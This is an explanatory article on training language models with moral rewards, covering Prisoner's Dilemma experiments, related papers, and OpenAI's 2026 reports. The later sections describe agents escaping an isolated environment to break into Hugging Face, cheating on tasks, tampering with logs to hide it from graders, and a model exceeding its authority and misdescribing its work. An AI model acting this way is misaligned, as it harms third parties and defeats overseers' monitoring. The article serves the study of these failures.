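The model was Gemma2-2b-it, which has about 2 billion parameters. Its prompt contained the table of points, both players' last moves, and a question about which action it would take to get the highest possible score. The actions had the labels "action1" and "action2", so that the model could not simply reproduce what its training data said about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any answer other than these two labels earned −6.

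Training ran for 1,000 episodes. In each one, the model played five games against a tit-for-tat opponent, or three against another model that was also learning. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusted the model to make well-rewarded answers more likely, and penalised it for drifting too far from the original model.

The goal in the prompt is to score points, but the moral rewards reinforce something else, so the model may learn, in part, to disregard that goal.

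The opponent's strategy is also hidden, and the agent can't infer it from the prompt. To tell whether the opponent is copying its moves, the agent would need to compare the opponent's last move with its own move from the round before, which the prompt leaves out. With a longer record, an agent that initially thought tit-for-tat and random play equally likely would raise its belief in tit-for-tat from 0.5 to 0.97 after five copied moves in a row.

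### What the rewards changed

Against the tit-for-tat opponent, the model with the game reward learned to defect. With the deontological reward, it avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and with the utilitarian reward it reached mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, it cooperated and defected about equally often but still learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator. When two models learned together, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

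Tennant and colleagues call the first of these models selfish, but it played badly by selfish standards. Over five games that start from mutual cooperation, always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 8 points, while always cooperating earns 15. In an endless game with discount factor γ, cooperation is better if

3 ÷ (1 − γ) > 4 + γ ÷ (1 − γ)

which holds for any γ above one third. The training probably credited each answer with little more than its own immediate reward, so the model became short-sighted. In the main experiment, then, the moral rewards asked for nothing that a patient selfish player would not have done anyway.

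To see whether the model could unlearn defection, Tennant and colleagues trained it on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. It unlearned the selfish strategy "to some extent". It cooperated less than models trained on moral rewards from the start, a difference the researchers attribute to its shorter moral training. They present these results in graphs, without exact percentages.

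They also describe the retrained models in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write in one place that these models played similarly to those trained only on moral rewards, and in another that every model with some other training fell further short of both moral standards. On a loosely related prompt, the model trained on points and then on the deontological penalty tended to return defection, while the model trained on the penalty alone tended to return cooperation. The earlier training on points may therefore still have had some effect.

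The experiments also lack a useful comparison with the untrained model, which rarely gave a permitted answer. Telling it in the prompt to follow a moral value didn't help, so the experiments don't show whether a model able to play would have responded as well to an instruction as to training. Training failed in one in six of the early runs because the model never produced a permitted answer, and the researchers excluded those runs.

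### Four other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four games with different payoffs, using the new action labels "action3" and "action4" and an opponent that moved at random. If a model had learned to maximise the players' total payoff, its choices should change with the payoffs. The last two columns below assume that the opponent cooperates half the time.

| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect | Average if the agent always cooperates | Average if the agent always defects |
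|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in every game. Cooperating is the best choice against a random opponent in Stag Hunt and Chicken, and it makes no difference in Bach or Stravinsky. Only Defective Coordination distinguishes a model that maximises the total payoff from one that always cooperates, and the utilitarian model did especially badly there. It had learned to cooperate, which happens to maximise the total in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

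Moral regret, the measure of success, is the highest moral reward available in a game minus the reward the agent received. This complicates the comparison because regret depends partly on the opponent's moves. An agent that always cooperates in Stag Hunt averages 5.5 rather than the maximum of 8 only because its opponent defects half the time.

The deontological model did better, with very little regret by its own standard in every game. The test was easier because the norm depends only on the opponent's last move, which the prompt always presented in the same format. In Defective Coordination, "cooperate" is just a name for the first action. Each player earns 4 if both choose the second action and 1 if both choose the first, so a rule against "defecting" protects neither player.

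After an opponent defected, this model mostly defected too, although it had learned in training to prefer cooperation in general. The reward is 0 for either choice in that situation, so it does not specify what the model should do.

### How much depended on the wording

Further tests changed the prompt and left the dilemma much the same:

| Change | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|
| Payoffs described in sentences | Very similar choices |
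| Only the rows or only the columns of the table reversed | Similar choices |
| Both rows and columns reversed | The selfish model appeared more cooperative than the moral ones |
| Meanings of "action1" and "action2" swapped | The selfish model appeared very moral, and the moral ones worse |
| A story about flatmates and cleaning, without numbers | Choices closer to random, but leaning the same way |
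| The Prisoner's Dilemma named, without numbers | Choices closer to random, but leaning the same way |

When the labels swapped meanings, the models kept choosing the label that had earned reward in training. A model that had learned a norm about betraying cooperators would have chosen according to what the labels meant. With unfamiliar labels, the models seem to have relied partly on the layout of the table.

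The training also affected responses to prompts without payoffs. Most of the models chose one label over 80% of the time when told only that they were playing a game and must choose "action3" or "action4". The deontological model favoured the first label, although nothing in the prompt made it the cooperative choice. The selfish model tended to choose the second label when its opponent had chosen the first, which Tennant and colleagues take as a sign that selfishness learned in one setting can spread to others. They acknowledge that a model may simply have learned to prefer a label because of its order.

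These experiments are good evidence that an explicit penalty can make a small language model follow a simple norm in a familiar format, but much weaker evidence that the model learned a moral principle.

### Beyond one small model

*MoralReason* (2025) uses written moral dilemmas instead of games and rewards a model for reasoning and deciding according to a chosen moral theory. On unfamiliar dilemmas, training raised the model's score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. The score peaked after 75 training steps and then declined. Training on virtue ethics had little effect, perhaps because the untrained model's score for it was already 0.586.

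A model that always cooperates is also easy to exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it earns nothing against a constant defector, who earns 4 each round. The utilitarian reward is still higher than if the model retaliated, because the players earn a total of 4 rather than 2. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a different training method on a 7-billion-parameter model. The resulting agents earned nearly the full rewards of cooperation when they played each other, but defected against an opponent that always defected.

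Designers can also train language models on moral preferences without using rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used economic formulas for selfish and moral preferences to generate example choices, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. Designers still have to specify in the formula how much morality counts relative to self-interest.

The problem persists in larger models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language-model agents in repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to behave morally, particularly when moral behavior lowered their own payoff.

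### When training rewards cheating

Tennant and colleagues controlled every reward their model received. Developers of large models use so many training tasks that some tasks reward unintended behavior, as a recent incident shows.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, in an environment that was meant to be isolated. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking and attributes part of it to training.

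In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It exploited a flaw to access the hidden library and copied it into its submission. This earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights and used them to change the time, which also earned a positive reward.

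OpenAI reviewed records of the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they act. It found that cheating increased over the training runs that led to the incident, and that probing of forbidden infrastructure increased over one of them. Most of the cheating was milder, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI adds that designers sometimes want an intelligent agent to take a shortcut, so it is hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts.

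Some models also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, for example by tampering with their outputs or message logs. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records changed the logs that graders and monitors saw. OpenAI also reported little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

Tasks with no honest solution seem to have made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more time to work.

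This evidence fits the view that rewarding cheating in training led to more serious misconduct later, but it comes from looking back at a few runs. OpenAI does not describe training the same model with and without the faulty rewards for comparison. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of training therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own review.

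OpenAI plans to use "alignment reward models", which identify and discourage unsafe behaviour, across its reinforcement learning. It describes this as applying existing techniques more widely. In discussing the lessons and planned changes, OpenAI doesn't say whether such a model had penalised the agents behind the incident during training, or how large any penalty was, so we can't tell whether ethical penalties failed here or were absent.

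In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave the models the standing instructions and software setup from its public coding product, without changing the reward. This could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym to less than 1% of its previous level. The wording of a prompt can therefore strongly affect a large model too, in this case for the better.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

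In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model could exceed its authority without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it also inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

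Like the norm about entering only by invitation, these norms depend on earlier events, namely what the user authorised and what the agent did.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes a trade-off. The model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This resembles choosing a penalty weight, but neither article reports whether OpenAI trained the model with penalties for exceeding its authority.

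### Proposals for safer training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning as a step towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". Two of the recommendations are that developers avoid giving positive reward for reward hacks and that they tune graders to penalise models that exploit their environment.

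These are different measures, and the difference matters most for impossible tasks. Suppose a correct-looking answer earns 1 and cheating produces one half the time. If the grader catches the cheating, it withholds the reward and subtracts a penalty P. With a probability d of being caught, cheating is worth

0.5 × (1 − d) − dP

The table shows how large P must be to make an honest attempt the better choice.

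| Chance of catching cheating | Honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time | Task has no honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No penalty needed | Above 0.06 |
| 50% | No penalty needed | Above 0.5 |
| 10% | Above 0.5 | Above 4.5 |

Withholding the reward is often enough to deter cheating when the agent has a fair chance of succeeding honestly. On an impossible task, an honest attempt earns nothing, so cheating remains worthwhile unless the grader catches every case or imposes a penalty. This supports another of OpenAI's recommendations, removing faulty tasks from the training data.

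However, a large penalty requires an accurate grader. Suppose P is 4.5 and the grader also flags 10% of honest attempts as cheating. An honest attempt with a 40% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 4.5 = −0.09, so the agent does better by not trying. Such errors are likely, since even OpenAI finds it hard to distinguish cheating from a clever shortcut.

The guidelines also recommend hiding the model's chain of thought from automated graders. If the grader penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without writing down its intention, just as the robot avoided its penalty by covering the camera. As a safeguard outside the reward, OpenAI prefers to have separate monitors read the reasoning and alert staff, who can stop the run.

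OpenAI has since come to rely more on such safeguards. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, describes new requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training the company relies heavily on monitoring and on isolated environments with no live internet access.
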